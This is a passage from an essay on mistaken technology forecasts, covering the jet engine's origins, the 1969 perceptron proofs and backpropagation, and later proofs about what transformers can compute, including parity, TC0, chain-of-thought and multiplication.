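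Constant argued that this kind of knowledge led people to the jet engine. The Cleveland history rejects that explanation for von Ohain and the other inventor, Frank Whittle, a British air force officer. It finds little evidence that the problem of blade tips nearing the speed of sound influenced either man. Both seem to have wanted a simpler engine that suited flight. Piston engines had become extremely complicated by then because designers had added cylinders for power, superchargers to compress the thin air at altitude, and intercoolers to remove the heat from the superchargers.

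This objection weakens Constant's account of motives more than his concept. Whittle did expect his engine to perform better at high speed and altitude, which fits the second half of the definition. The prediction about propellers was also sound, whether or not it inspired anyone.

A presumptive anomaly can also be mistaken, as the 1977 lithography forecast was. The propeller prediction was safer because its formula included flight speed. Designers could change the propeller's diameter and rate of rotation, but they couldn't lower the flight speed, because they wanted faster aircraft.

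### Why turbines looked hopeless

A gas turbine takes in air, compresses it, burns fuel in it and lets the hot gas expand through a turbine, a bladed wheel that drives the compressor. In a turbojet, the simplest jet engine, the remaining energy sends the gas out of the back at high speed, while in an industrial turbine it usually turns a shaft.

An inventor had patented the first gas turbine in the late eighteenth century. One reason progress was so slow is that the compressor uses a large part of what the turbine produces. Suppose that a perfect turbine would deliver 100 units of work and a perfect compressor would need 50. Real ones waste some:

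| Efficiency of each part | Turbine delivers | Compressor needs | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60 | 83 | nothing |
| 80% | 80 | 62.5 | 17.5 |
| 90% | 90 | 55.6 | 34.4 |

In this example, the engine can't keep itself running if its parts are less than about 71 percent efficient, and raising their efficiency from 80 to 90 percent nearly doubles the useful output. A modest improvement in the parts could therefore make the engine worthwhile, but an engineer who treated the poor efficiencies of existing machines as fixed would conclude that the idea was worthless.

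Whittle wrote of a "curious tendency" to assume that those low efficiencies were inevitable. He thought engineers could improve them greatly, and saw three further advantages to using a gas turbine in an aircraft. Cold air at altitude makes the engine more efficient. The aircraft's own speed rams air into the intake and helps the compressor. The turbine has to extract only enough energy to drive the compressor, leaving the rest for thrust.

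Fuel use was another objection. In 1923 Edgar Buckingham of the US National Bureau of Standards calculated that a simple jet at 250 miles per hour would burn about four times as much fuel as an engine and propeller for the same useful work (NASA gives five times), and would be much heavier and more complicated. He recommended against further research on jets, except possibly on devices to increase their thrust.

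His reasoning about fuel was good. In the usual idealised formula, the share of a jet's mechanical energy that moves the aircraft is:

2 / (1 + exhaust speed / flight speed)

With an exhaust speed of 600 metres per second, this gives a propulsive efficiency of 31 percent at 250 miles per hour and 54 percent at 500. A propeller does better at low speed because it moves a much larger mass of air and accelerates it much less. Buckingham recognised that the jet's disadvantage shrank as speed rose, and he limited his conclusion to the flying speeds expected at the time. Those speeds doubled within about two decades, so the error lay more in the advice to stop investigating jets than in his calculation.

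### The question of weight

By the early twentieth century, power stations widely used steam turbines, which are close relatives of gas turbines. Until the early 1930s, according to NASA, few people imagined that these heavy industrial machines could be made light enough to fly.

The best-known judgement that gas turbines were too heavy for aircraft reportedly came from a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences in 1940. In the usual quotation, the committee puts existing aircraft engines at about 1.1 pounds per horsepower and the lightest likely gas turbine at 13 to 15. The committee is said to have been studying engines for ships, which would explain the second figure, since a few extra tonnes matter little in a ship. The quotation often appears in collections of failed predictions, and it is worth checking the figures against the committee's report before relying on them.

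Pounds per horsepower is an awkward measure for a turbojet because the useful power from a given thrust depends on the aircraft's speed. One pound of thrust delivers one horsepower at 375 miles per hour. An engine that weighed one pound for each pound of thrust would therefore weigh 1.5 pounds per useful horsepower at 250 miles per hour and 0.75 at 500. It would also need no propeller or gearbox. A weight figure taken from an engine that turns a shaft in a slow ship includes none of these advantages.

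Whittle had run his first engine in 1937. On 27 August 1939, von Ohain's engine powered the Heinkel He 178 on the first flight by a turbojet aircraft, from Marienehe in northern Germany. If the committee meant that no gas turbine could drive an aircraft, it was already wrong when it reported, as Aiken had been about billing machines. It had some excuse, since the British and German governments kept their work secret. American officials heard about the British project in September 1940, when the government scientist Henry Tizard visited, but he told them very little.

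Secrecy explains only part of the doubt. In 1941, Britain sent an engine, plans and a team of technicians to General Electric, an American company with long experience of turbines. One of the British engineers recalled that the Americans refused to believe the engine would work until they saw it running.

Roy Fedden, a British engine designer, predicted in 1933 that the next decade's aircraft engines would not be radically different. NASA's historian calls this "wide of the mark", which is a little harsh, because air forces had no jets in regular service until 1944. Fedden was wrong, however, to think that a new engine would probably appear in cars first. He reasoned that aircraft engines had developed from car engines, but neither Whittle nor von Ohain came from car engine design.

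### What the two claims depended on

Air behaves in much the same way at the tip of any propeller, whether the blade is thick or thin and whether a piston engine or a turbine turns it. When the blade is fast, the air ahead has too little time to move aside. Evidence from slow aircraft was therefore useful for predicting what would happen to fast ones. Dickinson's percentage was less reliable because it also depended on how thin a blade could be.

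Industrial turbines were heavy because of what their owners needed. A power company wants a turbine that runs for years on cheap fuel, and it has little reason to pay for a lighter casing. That purpose had shaped the parts, but a new designer could change them. The limits worth examining were those set by metals and compressors.

Much of what the jet needed came from people who were trying to improve piston engines. A supercharger is a compressor, and both inventors began with the centrifugal type, which was already common in aircraft and simpler to build. General Electric had developed exhaust-driven turbines for its superchargers, along with alloys that could survive the heat. Those alloys were a complementary technology in the earlier sense, and also evidence, available before 1940, that a light turbine could work in an aircraft.

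Familiarity with turbines could mislead people too. When the US government set up a jet-propulsion committee in 1941, it left out the makers of piston engines and invited three makers of steam turbines. *Early Gas Turbines (2012)*, an article by engine historians, attributes the piston-engine makers' exclusion from jet work to the demands of wartime production. NASA's historian doubts this, because the steam-turbine makers were equally busy, and suspects officials feared that the engine companies would want to preserve the status quo. The committee favoured axial compressors, the type used in industrial steam turbines. These eventually prevailed, but they took longer to develop than the centrifugal compressor that Whittle had chosen.

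### Flying without a propeller

NACA built its Cleveland laboratory mainly for work on piston engines. One of its most elaborate facilities was a wind tunnel that reproduced the cold, thin air of high altitude. When the tunnel was ready in February 1944, the laboratory tested a jet engine first, before the B-29's troublesome piston engine. The tunnel tests solved many of the B-29 engine's problems, and the laboratory's work on piston engines was valuable during the war, but most of its facilities were obsolete by the time the war ended.

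By then the propeller's limit no longer limited aircraft, because a different system, the jet engine, had avoided it. Modern airliners use turbofans, jet engines that partly bring back the propeller. The turbine also drives a large fan inside a casing. Like a propeller, the fan gives a lot of air a gentle push, but the intake slows the air before it reaches the blades.

The remaining limits on civilian speed have more to do with cost, fuel and noise, as Concorde's losses suggest. The fastest civilian jet in operation has a top speed of Mach 0.95 (Daleo, 2026, *Bombardier’s Global 8000 Adds 2 More Records to Firm’s Portfolio*). NASA's experimental X-59 broke the sound barrier in 2026 and reached its target speed and altitude days later (Daleo, 2026, *NASA’s X-59 Is Picking Up the Pace*). It may soon fly over American communities.

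## Perceptrons and the proofs of 1969

The forecasts about lenses and turbines relied on numbers that people could dispute. A mathematical proof does not, but it covers only machines that fit its definitions. In 1969, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published a book of proofs about the perceptron, an early neural network. Their proofs are still correct, but the opinion they gave in the book about networks with more layers turned out to be wrong.

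### A machine for recognising patterns

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, designed the perceptron in the late 1950s to recognise visual patterns. His Mark I machine had 400 light sensors in a 20 by 20 grid. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991), a doctoral thesis based partly on interviews with the researchers, describes how the sensors fed 512 "association units", which in turn fed eight output units. Each association unit was connected to at most 40 sensors, and training changed only the connections to the output units.

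An output unit takes a weighted vote. If its inputs are x<sub>1</sub> to x<sub>n</sub>, each either 0 or 1, it gives the answer 1 when

w<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>x<sub>2</sub> + … + w<sub>n</sub>x<sub>n</sub> + b > 0

and 0 otherwise. An input with a positive weight w counts in favour of the answer 1, and an input with a negative weight counts against it. The bias b sets how much evidence the unit needs. To train the machine, someone shows it examples and adjusts the weights whenever it answers wrongly. Rosenblatt proved that if any set of weights does the job, this procedure will find one after a finite number of corrections.

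The newspapers expected much more. On 8 July 1958, *The New York Times* reported that the US Navy, which was funding the work, expected the machine to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. Five days later the newspaper ran the headline "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself", according to Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning, Massive Computers Said George Harrison*. Rosenblatt (1962) complained that the press had behaved like "a pack of happy bloodhounds", and cited an Oklahoma headline about a Frankenstein monster.

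Rosenblatt was partly to blame. In his laboratory's magazine, he had announced a machine that would recognise its surroundings "without any human training or control" (Rosenblatt, 1958), but the procedure he proved to work needs someone to tell the machine when it is wrong. In 1970 his colleague David Block admitted that no existing perceptron could begin to compete with a mouse.

### Exclusive or

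The simplest task that defeats a single unit is "exclusive or", which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A unit that computed it directly from the inputs would have to meet four conditions:

- for inputs 1 and 0, answer 1: w<sub>1</sub> + b > 0
- for inputs 0 and 1, answer 1: w<sub>2</sub> + b > 0
- for inputs 0 and 0, answer 0: b ≤ 0
- for inputs 1 and 1, answer 0: w<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub> + b ≤ 0

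Adding the first two gives w<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub> + 2b > 0. Adding the last two gives w<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub> + 2b ≤ 0. They can't both be true, so no such weights exist and no amount of training will find them.

A single unit can compute 14 of the 16 possible functions of two inputs, all except exclusive or and its opposite. With three inputs it can compute 104 of 256, and with four only 1,882 of 65,536, or about 3 percent. J. K. Hawkins called this limitation extremely severe in a 1961 review and gave exclusive or as his example, so specialists knew about it eight years before the book. Later accounts sometimes misstate the limitation. The Scientist's *Of Great God Cybernetics And His Fair-Haired Child* reports that a one-layer perceptron could not compute "x OR y", but two weights of 1 and a bias of −0.5 are enough to do so.

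Two extra units between the inputs and the output solve exclusive or. Researchers now call these hidden units:

- h<sub>1</sub> = 1 when x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>2</sub> − 0.5 > 0
- h<sub>2</sub> = 1 when x<sub>2</sub> − x<sub>1</sub> − 0.5 > 0
- output = 1 when h<sub>1</sub> + h<sub>2</sub> − 0.5 > 0

| x<sub>1</sub> | x<sub>2</sub> | h<sub>1</sub> | h<sub>2</sub> | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
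| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first hidden unit detects "x<sub>1</sub> but not x<sub>2</sub>" and the second detects "x<sub>2</sub> but not x<sub>1</sub>". *Lecture Notes*, a set of current university course notes, calls this construction the prototype of feature extraction. Hawkins knew that extra layers could compute any logical function, but nobody had a general rule for training them.

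### What the theorems cover

Minsky and Papert (1969), in *Perceptrons*, studied machines that work in two stages. A set of fixed units each computes a yes-or-no function of part of a picture, and a single output unit then compares a weighted sum of their results with a threshold. Without some restriction on the fixed units, there would be no limits to prove, because one of them could compute the whole answer. For example, a single fixed unit that receives both inputs can compute exclusive or. Minsky and Papert therefore limited how much of the picture each unit could depend on. They called the largest number of points that any one unit depends on the order of the perceptron.

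Parity, meaning whether the number of black points in a picture is odd, generalises exclusive or. Minsky and Papert proved that a perceptron can compute parity for a picture of any size only if at least one of its fixed units takes input from every point.

To see why, suppose the picture has n points and each unit is connected to at most m of them. Parity depends only on how many points are black, so averaging the weights over all rearrangements of the points keeps the answers correct. After averaging, the total vote is a polynomial of degree at most m in k, the number of black points. To get parity right, the vote has to switch between positive and non-positive every time k goes up by one, or n times between k = 0 and k = n. A polynomial needs a degree of at least n to switch that many times, so m must be at least n. For the Mark I's picture, one unit would have needed connections to all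 400 sensors, ten times as many as the design allowed.

The second well-known theorem is about connectedness, the question of whether a figure is all in one piece. Minsky and Papert first proved it for perceptrons whose units each see only a small circle of the picture. They drew four long figures that differ only at the two ends. The first figure is in two pieces. Changing its left end joins the pieces, and so does changing its right end, but changing both ends leaves it in two pieces again. The figures are so long that no unit can see both ends, so each change adds its own fixed amount to the vote. If S is the vote for the first figure, and L and R are the amounts that the left and right changes add, then:

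- first figure, in two pieces: S ≤ 0
- left end changed, connected: S + L > 0
- right end changed, connected: S + R > 0
- both ends changed, in two pieces: S + L + R ≤ 0

These are the four conditions for exclusive or, with S in place of b, and they contradict each other in the same way. The book extends the result to units that take input from a limited number of points anywhere in the picture. On a grid of 100 by 100 points with opposite edges joined, a perceptron that detects connectedness needs units that each take input from many hundreds of points.

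The perceptron was originally designed to recognise visual patterns, which includes telling one object from two. The theorem therefore shows that people can design a machine for a task and still choose parts that can't do all of it. Rosenblatt knew this was a weak spot, and in 1962 he had listed separating a figure from its background among the "most baffling impediments" to his theory.

Some of the theorems were favourable to perceptrons. A perceptron can determine whether a figure is convex, meaning that it has no dents or holes, using units that each take input from only three points. A unit fires if the two outer points are black and the point between them is white, and the figure is convex if no unit fires.

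Even when suitable weights exist, storing or finding them may be impractical. For some tasks, the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest grows faster than exponentially with the number of points. Minsky and Papert concluded that beyond about 20 points no simple analogue device could store the full range of weights. They also objected that a guarantee of eventually finding the weights is of little use if the search takes longer than trying every possibility.

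An ordinary computer program can test connectedness with very little memory by following the figure from point to point. The limit therefore applied to this kind of parallel machine, not to computers in general. Researchers have since proved comparable limits for transformers. Block replied in 1970 that people aren't good at these tasks either. Nobody can see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots, or which of the two spirals on the book's cover is connected. This was a fair defence of the perceptron as a model of human vision, but it did not refute the theorems.

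### The judgement about more layers

Near the end of the book, Minsky and Papert turned to perceptrons with many layers. In a passage that Olazaran quotes in full, they said they saw no reason to suppose that the perceptron's virtues carry over to these machines, and gave their "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile". They called confirming or rejecting this judgement an important research problem, and acknowledged that someone might discover "some powerful convergence theorem" for such machines.

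They offered very little evidence for the judgement. None of the theorems about limited order supports it, because those limits don't apply to hidden units that take the whole picture as input. Computing the parity of n points, for example, needs only one hidden layer of n units. Each unit takes all the points as input, and the k<sup>th</sup> unit switches on when at least k points are black. If the output unit adds the first unit's output, subtracts the second's, adds the third's and so on, the total is 1 for an odd number of black points and 0 for an even number. Minsky and Papert knew of machines whose first-stage units are themselves simple perceptrons that can take every point as input, and called them Gamba perceptrons.

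Their real evidence was that nobody had found a good way to train several layers. Rosenblatt had listed this as an unsolved problem in 1962, and a collection of his group's work, Rosenblatt (1963), includes a paper by Harry Kesten on convergence in one type of multilayer perceptron. Bernard Widrow at Stanford, whose group had built similar machines, told Olazaran that they "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded". The judgement therefore rested on the training methods of the day and on the disappointment of people who had wanted them to work. Although it described the situation in 1969 reasonably well, it was a poor basis for forecasting the whole lineage.

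### Whether the book stopped the research

American work on neural networks shrank to very little in the 1970s, and many people blame the book. *Minsky and Papert's Analysis*, a chapter of course notes, says the book "nearly killed" the research, but acknowledges that the downturn had several causes. Minsky himself said in 1981 that there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons before 1969 and that "our book put a stop to those". He said this was because he and Papert had solved all the easy problems and left nothing for students to do.

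By the dates in Olazaran's history, neural network research was already declining before *Perceptrons* appeared in 1969. Widrow's group had largely moved on to other work by the mid-1960s, and a group at the Stanford Research Institute gave up neural networks when its funding ran out in 1966. Rosenblatt continued, but he too was short of money before the book appeared. Marvin Denicoff, who worked at the Office of Naval Research, which supported Rosenblatt, remembered grants of $40,000 or $50,000. The Defense Department's research agency, ARPA, could pay hundreds of thousands or even millions, but it had chosen symbolic AI, the rival approach in which programs manipulate symbols by explicit rules. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971.

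This does not clear Minsky and Papert entirely. They may have discouraged people before the book came out, since many of their arguments were circulating by the mid-1960s and Minsky had published some of them in 1961. Their later accounts of their motives also conflict. According to The Scientist, Papert insisted that they had only wanted to clarify what neural networks could do. But Olazaran quotes the pair as saying that they were driven partly by seeing money and effort "dissipated" on misleading attempts to apply such methods. Papert also said that other AI researchers had taken the book as proof that neural networks were universally bad, although more than half of it was favourable to perceptrons. In his 1988 essay *One AI or Many?*, available from Daily Papert, he retells the episode as a version of Snow White, with himself and Minsky as the huntsmen and "Lord DARPA" (ARPA's later name)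 holding the purse.

In Olazaran's own view, the book gave a "last push" to a field already in crisis. In a later article, *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996), he argues that the book came to be read as a refutation of all neural networks because symbolic AI was growing in power and its proponents needed to justify its position.

His evidence on timing and money is good, though it relies on interviews conducted some twenty years after the events, when Rosenblatt and Block were dead. His claim that nothing in the book was intrinsically compelling goes too far. People could disagree about whether parity mattered, but a perceptron of limited order cannot compute it under any interpretation. The book's judgement about multilayer perceptrons did remain open to argument.

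Research on neural networks also continued elsewhere in the 1970s, including work by Teuvo Kohonen in Finland, Christoph von der Malsburg in Germany and Kunihiko Fukushima in Japan. Even Widrow's single units found a successful new use. He and his colleague Marcian Hoff had devised their training rule for recognising patterns, but engineers at Bell Labs used it in telephone equipment to correct distortion and cancel echoes. A modem of this type contained, in Widrow's words, a neural network "with one neuron". A single unit's inability to compute exclusive or did not matter there, because cancelling an echo requires only a weighted sum.

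### Training the hidden units

The difficulty with hidden units was deciding which of them to blame for a wrong answer. A unit with a sharp threshold gives no clue, because a small change in one of its weights usually leaves the output exactly as it was. Backpropagation, the method that David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made famous in 1986, replaces the threshold with a smooth curve. If z is a unit's weighted total including its bias, its output is

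1 / (1 + e<sup>−z</sup>)

which rises gradually from 0 to 1. Every weight now has a small, calculable effect on the error.

For a network with one hidden layer and one output, the calculation starts at the output. If y is the network's answer and t is the correct one, the output unit's share of the blame is

d = (y − t) × y × (1 − y)

where y × (1 − y) is the slope of the curve at that point. A hidden unit with output h, connected to the output unit by weight v, gets the share

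d<sub>h</sub> = d × v × h × (1 − h)

The procedure then changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the network's error. The change is proportional to both the error assigned to the unit the weight feeds and the size of the signal it carries. With more layers, the procedure assigns error in the same way, working back one layer at a time. It uses the chain rule from calculus. Paul Werbos had described the method for neural networks in his 1974 doctoral thesis, five years after *Perceptrons*, but few people noticed.

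In one of the 1986 demonstrations, a network learned to tell whether a row of six inputs was symmetrical. It needed only two hidden units, but it had to go through all 64 possible rows 1,425 times. On each side of the middle, the weights it learned were in the ratio 1:2:4. If the weights kept doubling for a row of 40 inputs, the largest would be 524,288 times the smallest.

In the expanded 1988 edition of their book, Minsky and Papert based their reply on growth of this kind. They argued that success on small problems did not show that the method would work on large ones, and that the field was repeating its old mistake. They had made the same point in 1969, when they warned of limits that would appear "as soon as the small model is scaled up to a usable size".

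The question was sensible in 1988, but the answer went against Minsky and Papert. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs used backpropagation to train a multilayer network to read handwritten postcodes from real mail. AlexNet, which won an image-recognition contest in 2012, had about 60 million adjustable weights in eight layers. Marcus (2003), in *Multilayer Perceptrons*, argues that such networks are not an adequate basis for cognition, but he treats them as the only explicitly formulated competitors to symbol manipulation. The line of research that Minsky and Papert had judged sterile produced most of the later successes of neural networks, with help from fast parallel chips that neither side had in 1969.

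None of this contradicts the theorems, which apply however a machine gets its weights. If each hidden unit in a network takes input from at most 40 points and a single threshold unit combines the hidden units' outputs, the network can't compute the parity of 400 points, even after training by backpropagation.

Backpropagation came into use without the kind of convergence theorem that Minsky and Papert had thought might prove them wrong. Rosenblatt's procedure is certain to find suitable weights if they exist. Backpropagation only reduces the error step by step from wherever it starts, so it can stop at a poor set of weights. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams acknowledged this in 1986 and reported that it rarely happened in practice.

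## Transformers, from translation to proofs about what they cannot compute

Backpropagation also trains the transformers behind current language models. Eight researchers, most of them at Google, designed the first transformer in 2017 to translate sentences. Others have since proved limits on what a transformer can compute, much as Minsky and Papert did for the perceptron. The main proofs apply only to a transformer that has to answer as soon as it has read its input, without writing out intermediate steps first.

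### A design for translation

The best translation networks before 2017 were mostly recurrent. A recurrent network reads a sentence one word at a time and updates a running summary after each word. It can't process the tenth word until it has finished the ninth, so it makes poor use of a GPU. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, dropped the running summary and let every word draw on every other word directly. They did this with attention, a mechanism that other researchers had already added to recurrent networks. It works like this:

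1. The network represents each word as a list of numbers, 512 of them in the standard version. Attention takes no account of word order, so the network adds numbers that encode the word's position.
2. From each list it calculates three shorter lists, called the query, the key and the value. Training sets the weights for these calculations.
3. To update a word, the network compares that word's query with the key of every word in the sentence, which gives each word a score.
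4. It turns the scores into shares that add up to 1.
5. It averages the values of all the words, weighted by their shares, and uses the result to update the word.

If q is the query, k<sub>j</sub> is the key of word j, and each has d entries, then

score s<sub>j</sub> = (q<sub>1</sub>k<sub>j1</sub> + … + q<sub>d</sub>k<sub>jd</sub>) / √d

share of word j = exp(s<sub>j</sub>) / (exp(s<sub>1</sub>) + … + exp(s<sub>n</sub>))

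Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become shares of about 67, 24 and 9 percent. In "the bank lowered its interest rates", a large share for "rates" would help the network translate "bank" as the German word for a financial bank, not a riverbank.

The network does this for all the words at the same time. Each layer has eight sets of queries, keys and values side by side, followed by a small ordinary network that processes each word separately. Six layers process the original sentence, and another six generate the translation one token at a time, using the tokens already generated.

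Researchers score translations with BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely the wording matches human translations. The larger transformer scored 28.4 from English to German. The previous best, 26.36, came from a combination of several networks that took over three times as much computation to train. From English to French, the larger transformer scored 41.8 according to the abstract and the results table (41.0 in the main text), a record for a single model. Training took three and a half days on eight GPUs.

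Vaswani and colleagues did not treat translation, the transformer's original purpose, as its limit. They also trained one to analyse the grammar of English sentences, and with little adjustment it came close to the best specialised systems. They planned to try images, audio and video next.

### Text, images and proteins

Developers needed only half of the transformer for general text. BERT, from 2018, uses the encoder, which reads text, and learned to fill in missing words. The GPT models use the decoder, which writes text, and learned to predict the next token. The layers changed little, but the training task was new, and the networks and their training texts became far larger.

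In 2020, researchers at Google applied a nearly standard transformer to images by cutting each picture into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and treating the squares as words. The model had to be trained on very large collections of pictures to beat networks designed for images. Proteins required more redesign. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, presented the same year, applies attention to related protein sequences and to pairs of amino acids, then uses further specialised layers to work out where each atom lies in space. The move to text was therefore close to exaptation, while AlphaFold 2 is better described as a redesign.

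### Parity again

In *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, Hahn (2019) returned to parity, this time for strings of 0s and 1s, and asked what happens as the string gets longer while the number of layers stays fixed.

The stronger result concerns "hard" attention, in which each attention unit reads only the position with the highest score. Hahn proved that a small fraction of the digits can be set so that the network's attention goes to them, and its answer then depends on at most a fixed number of the other digits, however long the string is. Changing one of the ignored digits changes the correct answer but not the network's, so the network must get some strings wrong.

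Practical transformers use "soft" attention, the weighted average described above. For these, Hahn proved that changing one digit in a string of length n changes the network's final numbers by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The network's confidence in its answer must therefore approach 50% as strings get longer. This doesn't prove that its answers are wrong. Hahn explained that proving an equally strong result for soft attention would settle a major open problem in mathematics.

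Hahn also cautioned that the results "need not constitute conclusive evidence for practical limitations", because for any maximum input length, one can build a transformer that computes parity perfectly up to that length.

Chiang and Cholak then built a transformer with soft attention that computes parity correctly at every input length (*Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, 2022). The first of its two layers averages the digits to get k/n, where k is the number of 1s and n is the number of digits. Each position i has a label i/n, and the layer marks the position whose label equals k/n, which is position k. In the second layer, one of two attention units gives more weight to odd positions and the other to even ones. The difference between their results shows whether the marked position, and so k, is odd.

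When n is even, the difference is less than 2/n<sup>2</sup>, so at n = 1,000 the network gives the right answer a probability of about 0.5000005. This fits Hahn's result, because the network always favours the right answer but hardly ever with much confidence. Chiang and Cholak could restore the confidence with a normalising step, but only in an idealised form that practical software doesn't use.

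They then tried to train a transformer of the same size to compute parity, and failed with every setting they tried. Their own solution depends on one weight so sensitive that a small error in it ruins the result, which makes the solution very hard to find by training. A network can therefore represent a solution that training fails to find, so a failed training run is evidence only about that way of training.

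The theory also led to a practical improvement. Chiang and Cholak noticed that a transformer trained on short strings could fail on long ones even when the answer depended only on the first digit, because the other digits diluted its attention. Multiplying the attention scores by the logarithm of the length fixed this. When they trained an English–Vietnamese translator only on short sentences, the same change raised its score on long ones by one BLEU point.

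### One pass and the class TC<sup>0</sup>

Merrill and Sabharwal proved a more general limit in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022). A transformer that answers in one pass can solve only problems in a class called TC<sup>0</sup>, assuming that the number of bits in each of the network's numbers grows only with the logarithm of the input length. This assumption is fairly realistic. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could take 2,048 tokens. The base-2 logarithm of that is 11, and the usual 16 or 32 bits are about one and a half to three times as many.

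The class is defined by circuits of threshold gates. A threshold gate takes inputs that are each 0 or 1 and checks whether at least, or at most, a set number of them are 1. It is a perceptron unit with equal weights. A problem is in TC<sup>0</sup> if there is a circuit for every input length n, and

- the number of layers stays the same however large n becomes;
- the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

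Merrill and Sabharwal also require a simple procedure that produces the circuit for any n. Parity is in TC<sup>0</sup>, since one hidden layer of n units can compute it. Their theorem is therefore consistent with Chiang and Cholak's construction.

Roughly, TC<sup>0</sup> contains the problems that enough processors working in parallel can solve in a fixed number of rounds. The transformer trains quickly because its calculations can run in parallel, and Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that this also limits it. They call this the parallelism tradeoff and speculate that any equally parallel design will face similar limits. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) later proves that the result holds even with numbers far more precise than any practical system uses, so adding bits does not remove the limit.

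Merrill and Sabharwal stated that their result concerns exact answers on sufficiently long inputs and doesn't cover a transformer that reads its own earlier output.

### Five cups

Suppose someone puts five cups labelled A to E in a row and reads out a list of swaps. The task is to give the cups' final order.

| Swap the cups in positions | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| 1 and 3 | C B A D E |
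| 3 and 5 | C B E D A |
| 2 and 4 | C D E B A |

Parity can be found by counting the 1s in any order, but the order of the cup swaps matters. Starting from A B C, swapping the first two and then the last two gives B C A, while making the same swaps in the opposite order gives C A B. With up to four cups, the problem can still be broken into stages in which order doesn't matter, but with five or more it can't.

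*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) uses the same example with balls and explains that the problem is complete for NC<sup>1</sup>, a class of problems that circuits can solve if the number of layers may grow with the logarithm of the input length. "Complete" means that if the cups problem were in TC<sup>0</sup>, everything in NC<sup>1</sup> would be too. According to *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025), any other task of this family can be converted into tracking five objects. Following a computer program, or a chess game in which each move gives only its starting and finishing squares, involves the same difficulty.

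The conclusion that a one-pass transformer can't track the cups depends on the assumption that TC<sup>0</sup> and NC<sup>1</sup> are different classes. Most specialists believe they are, but nobody has proved it, or even proved that any problem a computer can solve in a reasonable time lies outside TC<sup>0</sup>. In this respect the result is weaker than the 1969 theorems, which needed no such assumption.

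The theorem also implies little about lists of ordinary length. A network could combine the first swap with the second, the third with the fourth and so on, halving the number of items left each round. Ten rounds would handle 1,024 swaps, and 20 would handle about a million. If each round took two layers, 40 layers would be enough for about a million swaps. Given the assumption, the theorem means that any fixed number of layers fails at some length, but that length could exceed the length of any real document.

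Training is therefore the more likely cause when transformers fail on much shorter lists. Merrill and colleagues trained several types of network on a close relative of the cups task. Transformers with a fixed number of layers did not learn it, whereas a simple recurrent network needed only one layer. For this task, a network needs the running summary that the 2017 design removed. They also tested state-space models, a newer type meant to restore this ability. The leading versions failed too and were subject to the same bound, but a small change to the state-space design removed the limit.

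### Writing out the steps

Tracking the cups becomes easy if the model writes down the new order after each swap, as in the table. Each line depends only on the line before it and the next swap, so every step takes the same small amount of work. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) generalizes this. Without written steps, the number of layers limits how many calculations the model can do one after another, and writing T steps raises that limit to T.

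Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much a given number of steps adds. For an input of length n:

| Written steps | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| none | only problems in TC<sup>0</sup> |
| about log n | at most slightly more |
| about n | also anything with a fixed number of possible states, such as the cups |
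| up to any fixed power of n | exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

A problem is solvable in polynomial time if some program can solve it in at most a fixed power of the input length n, such as n<sup>2</sup> or n<sup>3</sup> steps. Such problems include sorting, solving systems of linear equations and most of what people use computers for. The proof shows how a transformer can imitate a simple computer by writing one step for each step the computer takes. With no cap on the number of steps, transformers can imitate any computer program, as *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains in its survey of such results.

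These results show what a transformer could do with suitable weights, not that training would produce those weights. They also assume an idealised form of attention and small changes to the standard layers. The number of steps may also be impractical. For an input of 10,000 tokens, a method that takes n<sup>2</sup> steps would require 100 million written steps.

The one-pass limit still holds if TC<sup>0</sup> and NC<sup>1</sup> differ, because the 2022 theorem explicitly excluded models that read their own output. A larger system escapes the limit by running the same network many times, with its earlier output as input. The 2017 transformer already fed each word of a translation back in so that the next word would fit, and a chain of thought uses the same loop as working memory. This exception was also known early, since Hahn's paper cites a 2019 proof that transformers with unlimited output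 steps can imitate any computer.

### Multiplication

Much of the argument about what transformers can do in practice has concerned multiplication. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested language models on multiplying two three-digit numbers. ChatGPT was right 55 percent of the time and GPT-4 59 percent. With larger numbers, accuracy fell to nearly zero.

They then trained GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million multiplications, up to three digits by three or two digits by four. It solved almost all new problems of those sizes but did badly on larger ones. Training it on written-out working gave the same pattern. They also tried training for much longer, in case a general method emerged late, at a cost of $50,000 without working and $40,000 with it. Performance on larger problems did not improve.

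The errors suggested that the models had learned shortcuts. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, and the first digit depends mostly on their first digits. The models often got these digits right in answers that were otherwise wrong.

Dziri and colleagues concluded that producing text one token at a time is a fundamental obstacle that "cannot be resolved by instructing the model to generate a step-by-step solution". This claim went beyond their evidence, which came from three models and a few training and prompting methods. The theory of written steps doesn't support it, and neither does the one-pass theorem, because integer multiplication is in TC<sup>0</sup>. If transformers can't multiply, the reason must be their training or their size.

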